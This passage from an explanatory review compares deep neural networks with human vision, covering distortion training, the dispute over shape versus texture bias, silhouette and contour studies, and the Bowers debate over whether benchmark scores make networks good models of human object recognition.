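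Blur training had the broadest effect, because it improved the networks' performance on noise as well as blur. Noise training helped greatly with noise and slightly with blur, and weather training helped least. All the networks trained on damaged pictures had thresholds that correlated better with people's than the networks trained on clean pictures did, and the noise-trained networks had the highest correlation.

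Parde and colleagues attribute the differences to severity, since networks trained on mild noise gained no more than those trained on weather. The result means that some training carries over and can bring networks closer to people, which is consistent with the 2018 finding that two kinds of noise can need separate training. AlexNet and VGG-19 date from 2012 and 2014, so the gain came from the training pictures, not a newer design. Because the pictures cleared gradually, the test doesn't show how the networks would compare with people after a single flash.

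Another approach is to change the pictures during training to roughly match how a child's eyesight matures. Networks trained this way in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) became more robust to distortion and relied more on shape.

The largest change has come from more training data. *LAION-C* reports that the best recent models match or outperform the best human observers even on distortions designed to be unfamiliar. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that distorted pictures favour people. Distortions reliably made networks fail in 2018, but with the strongest models they are now mostly useful for lowering accuracy enough to compare errors.

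### Shape and texture

The cue conflict pictures described earlier, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, are another kind of alteration. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify these pictures by texture, while people use the outline, and many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this. A conflict picture forces a choice between two cues, so it can show which one has more influence but not how much a network depends on either. The researchers suppressed one kind of information at a time. They shuffled large pieces of a picture to break up its overall shape, rotated small pieces to break up local shapes, smoothed surfaces to remove texture, and removed or swapped colours. People also saw altered pictures and either picked a label from a grid or answered "not clear". The researchers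 conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, and that modern designs and training methods reduce this reliance.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, 2026) reports tests with conflict pictures made from 3D models. In one condition, the pictures had no shading, so only the outline showed the object's shape. Five leading networks classified these pictures correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People, who were told which cue to use, were correct by shape in 87% of trials and by texture in 56%.

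The researchers describe networks as considerably more texture-biased than people. They calculate the bias as the share of correct answers that went to texture, which is 44% for networks (27 out of 62). The same calculation gives 39% for people (56 out of 143), a small difference, although the percentages aren't strictly comparable because people answered two separate questions. The figures suggest that the networks' main problem with these pictures was low accuracy on both cues, especially shape.

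The largest recent test appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes how the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, without an outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the details inside each object but destroyed the overall outline.

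No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently did worse than people. Südostschweiz attributes this to the networks' reliance on local detail and texture, whereas people prioritise the whole shape.

Silhouettes alone would be weak evidence for that explanation, because they are also unlike most of the photographs networks learn from. The conditions together are stronger evidence. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, networks should also struggle with pictures of isolated fur or dozens of tiny cats, and accuracy should fall more evenly across conditions.

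Newspapers have overstated the *iScience* result. The headline of ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026), for example, claims that AI is not as good as people at recognising objects. The result is about recognition when most of the usual information is missing. On ordinary photographs shown briefly, the networks described in earlier sections often did better than people.

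In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (2026), Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues showed 50 people and 1,038 networks everyday objects, such as bananas and shovels, broken into fragments of contour. In an earlier paper on this work, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist and colleagues reported that people recognised the objects from few fragments, while most networks barely did better than chance. Only models trained on billions of pictures came close to people, so networks may be able to learn to join fragments into an outline from enough examples.

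According to York University's account of James Elder's experiments, shape is the key to spotting animals quickly. A network that detects animals by fur or feathers could match people's accuracy on photographs without using the shape information people rely on at a glance.

### Whether scores mean anything without experiments

Bowers and colleagues (2023) raise this concern more generally in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argue that scores for classifying photographs and predicting people's errors and brain signals don't test which features produce the good predictions. Many researchers call deep networks the best models of human vision because they score higher than other models on these measures.

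Many features occur together in ordinary photographs, which makes it hard to tell which ones a network or a person uses. A zebra has stripes, a horse-like outline and usually some grassland behind it, so a network that relies on the stripes and a person who relies on the outline will often succeed and fail on the same pictures. A picture that separates the features, such as one of a zebra without stripes, can show the difference.

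Bowers and colleagues therefore want modellers to explain the results of experiments that manipulate one variable at a time to test a hypothesis, instead of competing to make the best predictions. They also argue that deep networks account for almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues with replies from other researchers. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, several of whom work on the Brain-Score ranking, object that the article offers no better model and that building a separate model for each phenomenon would fragment the field. They propose adding more comparisons between models and people to the public ranking. This would answer much of the criticism if the additions included controlled experiments, but a ranking that averages many tests can still hide a model's failure on the few that separate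 shape from texture.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. On this view, a network's failure with silhouettes counts against that network's design or training, and researchers can build and test another. Networks also have an advantage over theories stated in words because they give a definite answer for any picture, including altered ones.

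Linsley and Serre largely accept the criticism and propose better training data and learning methods. Parde and colleagues made two old networks more like people by changing only the pictures the networks learned from, which supports that proposal for blur and noise.

Wichmann and Geirhos take a position between these. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), they distinguish between networks as statistical tools, which can be useful whether or not they resemble people, and networks as models of how people see. They call networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects at a glance. In a reply to Bowers and colleagues, written with Simon Kornblith, they add that networks change quickly and that researchers often overcome the networks' limitations within a few years. They want models that both predict and explain.

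In their reply, Bowers and colleagues agree that deep networks will play an important part in modelling human vision. They still disagree with their critics about how to judge whether a network resembles people, and they blame hype for many unjustified claims that it does.
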